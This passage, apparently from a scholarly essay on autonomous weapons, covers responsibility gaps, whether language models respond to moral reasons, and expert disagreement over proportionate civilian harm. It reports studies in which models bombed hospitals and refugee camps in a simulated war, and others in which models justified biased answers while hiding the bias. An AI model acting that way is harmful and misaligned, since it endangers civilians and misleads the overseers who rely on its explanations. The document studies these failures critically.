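More broadly, Heller objects that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and feels the weight of every death. Heller cites decades of psychological research on how bias, stress and exhaustion distort people's decisions, especially in danger. In a firefight, few soldiers have time to reflect on the value of life, and most simply want to survive. Fighting from a distance does not necessarily make people more thoughtful. Heller quotes a drone pilot who compared remote combat to a video game and said it could get "a little bloodthirsty".

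Some operators are more troubled. Kalpouzos cites a study of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in which 4.3 percent reported symptoms severe enough to meet the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 percent of military personnel returning from deployment. But trauma is a poor measure of moral seriousness, since a soldier may be traumatised by what happened to him rather than by what he did, and a thoughtful soldier may never develop the disorder.

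Heller expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. He thinks nobody can refute a critic who still objects on principle. But he points out that such a critic would have to forbid the weapons even if they led to fewer civilian deaths.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller makes the opposite mistake by comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. They trace his figure of 94.78 percent accuracy at recognising objects to a company that classifies photographs of consumer products, and his figure of nearly 95 percent success at detecting weapons to a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure shows how a weapon would perform in a war. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform humans "an article of faith".

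This part of their reply is a factual claim that realistic trials could disprove. Both sides were partly arguing about machines that nobody had tested in the relevant conditions. If trials showed that a weapon caused much less unlawful harm than soldiers did, Heller would be right on this point.

Schwarz and Renic also raise an objection that no trial could settle. They say that the critics' case requires only that humans understand what they are doing, not that they be good. For example, soldiers sometimes shoot at a suspected enemy position to make whoever is there reveal themselves. They don't know whom they might hit, but they know what it means to kill a person, and they can take responsibility for it. Schwarz and Renic argue that flawed humans made the laws of war for other flawed humans, and that a machine without this understanding remains outside those laws.

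It is hard to say how much a soldier's understanding of death helps the people in the building. If the soldier fires anyway, those people are no better off.

Leveringhaus argues that autonomous weapons would remove the chance for a soldier to refuse to fire, as soldiers have often done even under orders. An autonomous weapon will carry out its programming, so nobody can reconsider the decision at the last moment. This matters even if every killing is lawful, because the law often permits soldiers to kill people whom they could spare out of pity. A weapon that followed the law perfectly would kill some of those people. Leveringhaus regards this as a real loss, but thinks a large enough reduction in casualties could justify it.

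### Do current AI systems respond to moral reasons?

The claim that machines cannot act for reasons was easier to accept in 2015, when no program could discuss a moral problem sensibly. Language models now can, and philosophers disagree about what this shows.

*Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current models arguably show some "reasons-responsiveness", the capacity to recognise reasons and change one's behaviour in response. An agent can have this capacity without always doing the best thing. A model that helps people well has to keep track of their reasons for wanting things. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues instead that a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs, so its words have meaning because people give them meaning, and it is not committed to anything it produces. He also argues that choosing an output partly at random does not make the model its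 author.

Suppose a targeting model recommends holding fire when a report mentions a child in the building and recommends attacking when the child has left. If it did this reliably, even in unfamiliar cases, it would be reasons-responsive in at least a weak sense. Keshet could accept this and still deny that the child's presence was the model's reason for holding fire. Experiments can test whether a system responds to the right facts, but they cannot settle whether that is enough for acting on a reason.

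Even the factual question is hard to answer. In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, explained in *Nature* why existing tests cannot prove that a model is morally competent. They distinguish moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, producing them for appropriate reasons. According to UAB, one author's university, they consider proof of competence important before anyone relies on AI for tasks such as allocating organ transplants. Proof is difficult because a model may copy the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the "facsimile problem".

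A machine that imitates moral reasoning well may fail when the morally relevant facts are less obvious. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov et al. (2025) object that most tests use dilemmas that already highlight these facts. They wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than humans at finding them. This is worrying for military uses, because an intelligence report may mention a school bus only in passing.

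Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points a good analysis should cover. When models wrote free-form analyses, even the best covered only about 60 to 75 percent of the checklists. Zhu and Lazar thought this was unfair, because nobody writing an essay mentions every relevant point, so they asked the models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 percent of the philosophers' points, compared with 71 percent in its essays. The models also raised many relevant points the philosophers had missed.

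However, a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81 percent in the same test, although its essays had covered only 54 percent. If a model this small can list most of the relevant considerations, listing them is weak evidence that they guide what a model does. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that writing a checklist shows knowledge, but organising that knowledge into a reasonable answer is a different ability. They also cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details changed models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

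*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares models' explanations with their choices. Across 13 models, the explanations nearly always used the language of the most advanced stages of moral development, which few people reach. The models used this language for very different dilemmas, and the stated justification sometimes did not fit the chosen action. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that training may have taught the models to sound morally mature, but the evidence for this cause is only correlational.

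### What would count as evidence

The same paper proposes a test that could distinguish moral reasoning from imitation of moral language. Researchers would write pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive moral language favours one action and sound reasoning favours another. A model that only imitates moral language should make systematic errors on these pairs.

Researchers could also test a military system by changing one fact at a time. The recommendation should become more favourable to an attack if the apartment block beside a target is empty rather than full. It should not change if the block is painted a different colour, if the report describes the enemy in angrier words, or if the residents belong to the attacker's own ethnic group. A system that passed thousands of such tests, including ones unlike its training examples, would be responding to morally relevant facts, at least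 in its outputs.

A system's explanation of its decision is limited evidence of its actual reasons. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased a model's answers and the model justified them without mentioning the bias. Researchers can trace some of the causes of an answer inside smaller models, but not yet well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on moral considerations. People also invent reasons for their decisions, so an inaccurate explanation does not by itself distinguish a machine from a soldier.

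Better methods might one day show that a system's moral verdicts depend on moral considerations. This would weaken the second premise of Purves and colleagues, but they could still say that the system lacked the necessary beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Researchers can test for moral competence if it only means using morally relevant information properly, but current language models do not have it if it also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

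### A weapon that could refuse

If a future weapon had beliefs about right and wrong and acted on them, the right-reasons objection would no longer apply automatically. We would have to ask what its reasons were, as we do with soldiers, and they might be more like the racist's than the captain's.

If a machine could act for moral reasons, Heyns's objection would be weaker, since the weapon would have morality, although it might still not be mortal. Asaro's demand for a human judgement in every case would stand, because it concerns who may authorise a killing rather than how well they reason. Sparrow's objection would also stand as long as people found such weapons disrespectful.

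Leveringhaus's objection would be weaker against a weapon with its own reasons, because that weapon might refuse to fire. *Against Coercion* asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to its own. Such a weapon might spare a frightened conscript whom the law allowed it to kill. It might also refuse a lawful order to defend a trapped platoon because it valued nearby civilians more than its commander did. An army that wants dependable weapons would therefore have good reason not to build one like this.

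## Who is responsible when a machine makes the trade-off

Even a dependable weapon cannot answer for the people it kills if it has no reasons of its own. Investigators can ask a soldier who killed civilians what he saw and why he fired, and a court can punish him if he acted wrongly. If an autonomous weapon killed them, investigators may not know whom to ask. A responsibility gap exists when a machine made the decision and no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm.

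Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. With ordinary machines, this usually makes it clear who is responsible. For example, you are responsible if you burn down your house while using a candle normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that uses data on the building's traffic to adjust itself and shorten waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what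 they do. He argues that society must either give them up, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

But the manufacturer could have predicted that a lift which learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people, even if nobody could say when. Much of the later debate about weapons concerns whether that kind of foresight is enough to hold someone responsible.

### Sparrow's three candidates

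Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) raised the same problem for war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has made no mistake about the facts, but perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI does it.

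Sparrow starts from the premise that a war is fought justly only if someone can answer for each death in it. He thinks we owe this even to our enemies, because otherwise we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Courts also cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. Sparrow accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he thinks it is wrong to use a weapon that typically does so.

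He then considers the programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, the more a machine learns from its own experience, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom we do not blame for what their grown children do.

The commander who ordered the mission seems a better candidate, because we already hold officers responsible when their artillery shells land in the wrong place. But Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish an officer for a decision the officer did not control. A shell does not choose its target, whereas if the weapon really makes its own choice, the commander's orders influence that choice without determining it.

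The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. Destroying a computer would not be punishment unless the computer could suffer in a way that might move us to pity. But a computer that could suffer like that would matter as much as a human soldier, so armies would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

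If none of the three is responsible, using the weapon is unfair to its victims, because nobody answers for their deaths. If the army blames the commander anyway, that is unfair to the commander. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares them to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not fully understand what they are doing.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than it first seems to. He put the weapons of 2007 in the same class as other long-range weapons that may go astray. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, stress that the problem he describes arises only for a machine that can choose its own ends but cannot suffer.

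In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) objects that Sparrow would have to forbid even a war in which machines fought only each other and no human died. The objection seems mistaken, because Sparrow's condition applies only to decisions that might threaten human life.

### A strike the commander would have refused

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to hunt rocket launchers. Beforehand, she gives each launcher 100 points and subtracts 20 for each expected civilian death. The weapon finds a launcher beside a farmhouse and estimates that a missile will kill four civilians. The strike scores 20, so the weapon fires, and a family of four dies. The commander is appalled when she reads the report. When she chose the points, she was thinking of strikes that might kill one or two people, and she would have refused this one.

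The strike may well have been lawful, since reasonable commanders could disagree about whether destroying a launcher justified four deaths. It also doesn't fit Sparrow's argument well, because the weapon only applied the commander's own fixed values.

Now suppose she had sent a learning weapon, which scores launchers by what it has learned from earlier strikes. She expected it to give a launcher like this one about 60 points, too few for it to fire. But the software had found a pattern nobody had noticed, that launchers near farm buildings were often about to fire, and it gave this one 100. The family still dies, but it is less obvious that the commander made the decision.

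### Answering for the decision to deploy

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that a partly autonomous weapon relieves its commander of responsibility. They use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, armed abducted children and sent them out to kill. He is responsible for those killings, however much the children decided for themselves, because he knew what would follow when he armed them. They contrast this with the murder of the British toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen that murder, nobody was fully responsible for it.

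By this standard, the commander is responsible for what the fixed-value weapon did. She could have divided 100 by 20 and seen that the weapon would accept any strike with fewer than five expected deaths. She may have made an honest mistake, because people find it hard to express such values in numbers. But DeWees and colleagues advise commanders to check their points against imagined choices first, and she would have found the problem by trying one example with four deaths.

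Her responsibility for the learning weapon depends on what she knew. If testers had told her its scores were sometimes badly wrong, she took that risk with other people's lives. If they had assured her the scores were stable, she can explain why she launched the weapon but not why the family died. She can't honestly tell the relatives that the launcher was worth four lives, because she never thought so.

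Champagne and Tonkens suggest deciding who is responsible in advance, with what they call a "blank check". A president or general would publicly agree to take the blame, and the punishment, for whatever the weapons did, much as a ship's captain already accepts blame for her officers' misconduct even when nothing she did caused it. If nobody agrees, the army should not use the weapons. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* makes a similar proposal for decisions about whether to use force at all, and would give the responsibility to oversight bodies.

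A signature would identify someone to answer for the farmhouse whichever weapon the commander had used. It would also give that person a strong reason to demand thorough testing. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy. If I volunteered to serve a stranger's prison sentence, the court would be punishing someone who hadn't committed the crime. Champagne and Tonkens accept that the signer is linked to the harm by agreement rather than by having caused it, but they think some fair retribution is better than none.

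### Sharing the responsibility

Sparrow considers the programmer and the commander separately, but several people may be partly responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem because it already distributes responsibility among many people. Simpson and Müller would have regulators set standards, engineers meet them and commanders stay within the stated limits. They would hold responsible whoever fails to do their part.

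The commander bears most of the blame for the fixed-value weapon, and any staff officer who approved her numbers without checking them bears some. Blame is harder to assign for the learning weapon, because the engineers may have tested it carefully, the regulators may have followed good standards and the commander may have kept to the instructions. If they all took reasonable care, there is no fault to divide among them.

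Another possibility is to hold the army as a whole responsible. Devitt (2022) discusses the work of Neta Crawford, who separates genuine accidents from civilian deaths that result from an army's rules, procedures and choice of weapons. Crawford thinks armies often pass off such deaths as accidents or blame a few bad soldiers. If an army subtracted 20 points per death throughout a campaign, the deaths at the farmhouse would result from policy. Critics object that an organisation cannot feel guilt, but it can still pay compensation and change how many points it subtracts.

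### Accepting a known error rate

Simpson and Müller also address failures that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Engineers do not build a bridge to survive every possible flood. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability that a system ought to have.

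A single failure may not show whether a product is reliable enough. Suppose it is acceptable for a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient then doesn't show that the drug falls short of this standard. The company is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it is not to blame if the drug meets the standard. Simpson and Müller think a weapon could likewise have an acceptable error rate, such as one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants.

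Unlike patients who choose to take a drug, however, enemy civilians do not agree to face a weapon. So Simpson and Müller require that the weapon put those civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. Civilians then benefit too, like villagers below a dam. The dam might burst, but they are less likely to drown than before it was built.

The distribution of risk matters as well as the total number of deaths. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. A government could cut this to 11 by almost eliminating the risk for 19 million people and raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Simpson and Müller object that this makes a million people five times more likely to die for the sake of everyone else. They see much less wrong with removing the risk for half the population and halving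 it for the rest, which would leave about 10 deaths, because everybody is safer even though some benefit more than others. They think the right kind of autonomous weapon would resemble this second case, since it would remove the risk to the soldiers it replaced and reduce the risk to enemy civilians.

An acceptable error rate does not excuse what the fixed-value weapon did at the farmhouse, because such a rate covers failures to do what people intended. The weapon found a real launcher, estimated the deaths correctly and followed the commander's numbers, so the fault was in the intention she had written down.

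Whether anyone is to blame for the learning weapon's mistakes depends on its overall record. Suppose it wrongly kills civilians in one attack in 100, human pilots do so in three in 100, and engineers cannot lower the weapon's rate. Nobody would then be to blame for the farmhouse, although the army might owe compensation. But the comparison has to cover the whole campaign. If the army attacked five times as often because its pilots were no longer in danger, there would be five wrongful attacks for every three before, and the weapon would fail the test.

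Simpson and Müller conclude that states should "Regulate; don't ban". They do not fully close Sparrow's gap, because they accept that an army may knowingly use a weapon that will cause some wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow tolerates such deaths only as unusual accidents.

### Letting a machine make the tragic choice

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, which most people in this debate assume is a bad thing. He mostly discusses hospitals and public services rather than war, but the choices he has in mind resemble a commander's.

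Danaher calls a choice tragic if it involves a conflict between obligations or values that no decision can resolve. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she failed the other. Danaher borrows an explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire, because the obligation or desire you don't act on can remain after the choice. If you want to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, and choose Aruba, you may go on wishing you had seen New York. By contrast, if you believe you got married on a Friday and then learn it was a Saturday, the false belief disappears.

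People cope with tragic choices by pretending there was no conflict, by accepting responsibility or by passing the decision to somebody else. Accepting responsibility can bring lasting guilt, and blame from others for a choice that had no good answer. Passing the decision to other people may only move the distress to them, as when Facebook employs moderators to look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. Danaher thinks it is safe to assume that present machines feel no such distress. So he would sometimes let a reliable machine make a tragic choice, and would not then look for a person to hold responsible.

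The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let software allocate their resources remain responsible for the result. Danaher replies that choosing who makes a decision is different from making it. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may sensibly ask an arbitrator to divide it, and they are not responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, whether or not they delegated it.

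The comparison with an arbitrator works poorly in war because the family in the farmhouse never agreed to the weapon, whereas both farmers agree to the arbitrator. The commander who used the fixed-value weapon still made the trade-off, but she made it earlier, when she entered the number 20, and without knowing who would die.

Danaher accepts that software can make trade-offs more explicit, but argues that a system whose weighing nobody can inspect may sometimes be better. Such a system might spare a commander some anguish, but it would also make it harder for investigators to tell whether the harm was excessive. Danaher warns that people could misuse his argument to avoid blame. An army at war would have an obvious motive to do this by describing its choices as tragic. Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice.

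### Guilt after a justified killing

In *Political Action*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) takes nearly the opposite view of what remains after such a choice. He argues that a person can do the right thing and still be guilty of a moral wrong, a problem he calls "dirty hands". In his example, a new leader who has promised to end a colonial war learns that a captured rebel probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. The leader believes torture is always wrong, but orders it to save the residents. Walzer thinks the leader must accept his guilt, and that his willingness to bear it is the only evidence he can offer that he is a moral man. Walzer therefore wants such decisions to be made by someone who has scruples about them.

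A lawful strike is a milder case than torture. Walzer contrasts his leader with Saint Augustine's melancholy soldier, who is sad about killing in a just war but does nothing wrong. Other Christians were less sure that such soldiers were blameless. In the fourth century, Basil the Great distinguished killing in war from murder, but suggested that soldiers with unclean hands should perhaps stay away from communion for three years.

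Simpson and Müller borrow the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right, which is useful for thinking about the deaths of bystanders. Someone infringes a right by acting against it, perhaps with good reason, and violates it if doing so is wrong. The mother and child in Solis's case had a right not to be killed, and the captain infringed it even if he was justified in firing. So he may owe their relatives something, such as an explanation or an apology, without being guilty in the way a torturer is.

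If Walzer's idea extends to strikes like these, somebody has to accept responsibility for what the weapon did at the farmhouse. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) holds that every option open to a military leader leaves some "moral residue", and it distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log of who entered the number 20 and when would not be enough, since the commander could still refuse to accept that a family had died because of it.

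Danaher and Walzer agree that a tragic choice leaves a moral burden, but disagree about whether a person should have to bear it. Danaher has a point about soldiers who did nothing wrong, because guilt can ruin their lives without helping the dead. But an officer who expects to feel guilty about the deaths may look harder for an alternative, as the captain did before he fired. If a machine made such choices and nobody expected to feel guilty, commanders might not look as hard. This is a guess about psychology that researchers could test.

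### Overseers who take the blame

Armies often promise that a human will approve every attack. Sparrow doubted in 2007 that this would last, because fighting is getting faster and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. He also noted that a person's decision may depend on earlier decisions by software. If a display marks an aircraft as hostile and the pilot has seconds to react, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible for shooting it down.

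Blame may still fall on the human who happened to be closest. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Danaher cites her work on self-driving systems, whose users take the blame for accidents although they had no say in the design.

Devitt applies the idea to military operators. Armies tend to explain war crimes by pointing to "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost their judgement under stress. She adds "cooked apples", good people whom the army has put in a position where they cannot act well. She argues that a person deserves blame only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are free to decide. She expects society to punish operators anyway, while the people who designed and deployed the system escape.

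Suppose the weapon at the farmhouse had needed approval from a junior operator. Her screen showed a launcher, a score of 20 and a button, and she had ten seconds to decide. The screen did not show how many people would die or how much value the calculation gave each life. She pressed the button, as she had for every positive score that week. Her approval would satisfy a rule that a human must decide, but she would fail at least the first of Devitt's conditions. The people who designed the screen and set the time limit had much more control over the result than she did.

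The general who signs a blank check knows the terms and can refuse, whereas the operator may not realise that she has accepted the blame. Devitt adds that such operators may stop caring about their work or suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress about having taken part in something they believe was wrong. The usual remedy is meaningful human control, which would have to give the operator enough information and time to refuse.

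### When everything was legal

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Elke Schwarz, who with Renic had earlier replied to Heller, criticised the whole direction of this work. She argued that efforts to make military AI "responsible" mostly concern compliance with the law of armed conflict and other legal requirements. In her view, they turn responsibility into something engineers can build into a system and overlook that lawful acts may still be wrong. She had already written in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" from warfare that relies on AI.

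Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for making a pledge in return. For her, being responsible means answering to other people, including those harmed by an attack, and seeing them as human beings rather than data. She wants armies and governments to ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future.

The farmhouse strike shows why legal compliance may not be enough. If four deaths were not excessive, a legal review would find nothing wrong, and the army might send the weapon out the next night with the same numbers. Yet the commander herself thought the strike should never have happened.

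But legal compliance at least gives investigators something definite to check, whereas it is much harder to test whether a weapon will make the future more violent. Regulation can also go beyond the law. Simpson and Müller demand that a weapon endanger civilians less than human soldiers would, which is a moral standard, and regulators could measure whether a weapon meets it.

An army could also meet part of Schwarz's demand without changing the weapon. It could tell the family's relatives who chose the number, what it was and why that person chose it, and let the relatives reply.

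## Experiments on how experts and language models weigh civilian harm

A commander who subtracts 20 points for each civilian death could more easily justify that number to the victims' relatives if most competent officers would choose a similar one. The standard of the reasonable military commander suggests that their answers should at least be close. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, tested whether such judgments agree, apparently for the first time. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens chosen to resemble the American public. The full study appeared as *Unreliable Protection* (2020), by De Wijze, Statman and colleagues.

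### A headquarters and an air base

Participants read about an invented war in which country B has invaded country A to annex part of it. After two weeks of serious losses on both sides, A gets a chance to bomb the headquarters of B's general staff, which would badly damage B's ability to run the war. In a second story, the target is a fairly small air base, and B has two others. Both targets are next to a densely populated area, and the chance to attack will probably be gone by the next day. A has no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

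Participants first decided whether each target was legitimate, leaving civilian deaths aside. Those who judged it legitimate could then say that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, or up to a number of civilian deaths they specified. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. Other participants read that about 30 civilians would die and then judged the attack.

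The first two answers are hard to reconcile with the proportionality rule, which allows some civilian deaths for a valuable target but not an unlimited number. Academics and officers mostly avoided them, while the public split fairly evenly between the two extremes and a number. So the experts understood the rule in the abstract. But the numbers they filled in varied enormously:

| Most civilian deaths allowed | Academics | Officers | US public |
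|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

The averages are useless here, because a few people gave gigantic numbers. The officers' average for the air base was 30,888.

Suppose an attack on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians. Of the officers who gave a number, at least half set their limit at 50 or less and would have to call the attack excessive, while at least a quarter set it at 200 or more and would have to allow it. The officers came from only two armies, and they all read the same page of text outside combat.

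Statman and colleagues proposed a lenient test of agreement, which a group passes if the middle half of its answers spans a range no wider than its median answer. The academics' answers about the headquarters failed, with a range of 450 and a median of 125. Separating Americans from everyone else improved agreement slightly. The non-American academics came closest to passing, with a range 1.15 times their median for the headquarters, and the American officers were furthest from it, at 5.43 times. Academic discipline and combat experience made no real difference.

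American academics and officers accepted more civilian deaths than those from other countries and disagreed more among themselves. The wider spread may partly reflect how people perceive quantities, since the difference between 400 and 500 feels smaller than the difference between 10 and 110. But that doesn't explain why the Americans' numbers were higher. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers found it most interesting that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones.

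The experts did better on sensitivity to relevant facts. A headquarters is worth more than a small air base, so a person who applies the rule should accept more deaths for it. The researchers divided each participant's limit for the headquarters by their limit for the air base. On average, this ratio was clearly above 1 for academics and officers, but not for the public. The officers' median limit was 50 for both targets, so the effect is visible only when comparing each officer's two answers.

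The third test was resistance to bias. Answers should not depend on the order of the two stories or on whether the attack lies in the past or the future. Statman and colleagues conclude that these irrelevant details swayed the academics about as much as the public, and found no such effect among officers. The evidence for this is thin, because none of the effects is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, including the academics' tendency to allow more deaths if they read about the headquarters first.

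Only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters. Some of the others had received the version with 30 deaths, and some had declined to name a limit. We don't know whether people who are willing to give a number think like those who are not, which is another reason to be cautious about all these figures.

### No answer key

Engineers usually test software by comparing its answers with correct ones. Suppose one model sets the limit for an attack on the headquarters at 60 civilian deaths and another sets it at 190. Both numbers fall within the middle half of the officers' answers and of the academics' answers, so neither model is demonstrably wrong. Yet if an attack were expected to kill 100 civilians, the first model would reject it and the second would permit it. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute that the researchers had hoped experts would supply a coefficient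 for converting military value into permitted civilian deaths, but "Nobody can actually say what this number should be".

Even if a correct number exists, a developer needs an authoritative source for it to grade a machine's answers, and the obvious sources contradict each other.

The legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer is less alarmed in his response, which was published with Statman and colleagues' report. He attributes part of the spread to the vagueness of the rule and part to real moral disagreement, which ranges from people who oppose every such killing to people who would accept any number for a large enough gain. He thinks the rest comes from different guesses about what the attack would achieve. The stories described the advantage only in words, so one officer may have imagined the war ending a month sooner and another a few days of confusion at B's headquarters.

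Kremnitzer would therefore express military advantage in lives saved wherever possible. This might narrow the range, although the Israeli lawyers in Noll's story were weighing lives against lives and still disagreed. Kremnitzer also suggests asking how many of our own civilians the enemy could justifiably kill for a similar advantage. This question can reveal a double standard even if nobody knows the right number. For example, an officer might allow 50 deaths in an attack on the enemy's headquarters but call 20 deaths an atrocity when the enemy bombs ours. Researchers could ask an AI system the same two questions.

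Another respondent, Amichai Cohen, thinks the study looked for something the rule was never meant to provide. On his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders take precautions. They must gather intelligence about who is nearby, plan to reduce the harm, warn people where they can, leave the decision to whoever knows most about its effects, and investigate afterwards. He notes that international tribunals have convicted people of breaking the rule in only a few cases, and that in all of them the accused had also neglected precautions. It would be much easier to check whether software had taken these steps than whether its limit on civilian harm was right. But a commander who has taken every precaution may still have to decide whether to launch an attack that will kill 100 civilians.

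Statman and colleagues would keep the rule. They note that experts agree about extreme cases, and that the drafters may have had only those in mind when they wrote "excessive". In doubtful cases, they suggest that a state should hold back unless its existence is at stake. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a later article on the study's philosophical implications, argues however that the experts' disagreement casts serious doubt on whether they can give practical guidance at all. It proposes to look at proportionality through virtue ethics, the tradition that judges an act by the character it expresses. On this approach, we might ask whether a commander showed the concern for civilians that a decent officer would, as the captain did when he tried other ways to clear the building. This test suits people better than software, because a machine might imitate the outward signs of concern, which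 would restart the dispute about acting for reasons.

Even without an answer key, researchers can still measure whether a machine answers questions about the clear rules correctly, whether its judgements change with relevant facts but not with irrelevant ones, how closely those judgements match those of particular people, and how it behaves when it has to act. Each of the experiments on language models covers one or two of these.

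### Strikes on hospitals in a simulated war

Experts may disagree about how much civilian harm a military gain can justify, but the law forbids attacks aimed at civilians, whatever the gain. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models would respect this rule in a simulated war. The same model played all six invented nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On each turn, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were measures short of a strike, such as diplomacy and cyber operations. The other 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on purely civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

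Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, and set ten of each 30 in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. All three models attacked civilian sites:

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Average deaths per strike, early turns | Average deaths per strike, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
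| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The last two columns leave out strikes on military targets. Across the three models, the average rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The choice of model mattered more than the region.

Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. If every nation used all its actions, a run contained 252, so even LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes made up less than 1.5 percent. That low percentage does not lessen the harm to people in a hospital that is bombed, and a staff officer who proposed bombing a hospital in two out of three exercises would be dismissed.

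The rising death toll is harder to interpret. Drinkall gave each type of target a fixed number of deaths, based on three real attacks from the past ten years: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital and 221 for a residential area. The average can therefore rise only if the models pick different kinds of targets, and a single choice can change it substantially. If a run contains 17 strikes on dual-use sites with an average of 14 deaths, adding one strike on a hospital raises the average to about 25.

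Drinkall's experiment measures conduct in a game, mostly whether the models leave civilian targets alone. That is a different rule from proportionality. The targets had no stated military value to weigh against the deaths, and a model could not reduce the harm by attacking the railway station at night. The results therefore don't show how many deaths a model would accept for a given military gain.

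Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that no humans played the same game for comparison. Gemini had a lower rate than LLaMA, which suggests that these failures are not inherent to language models. Developers have long since replaced all three models.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

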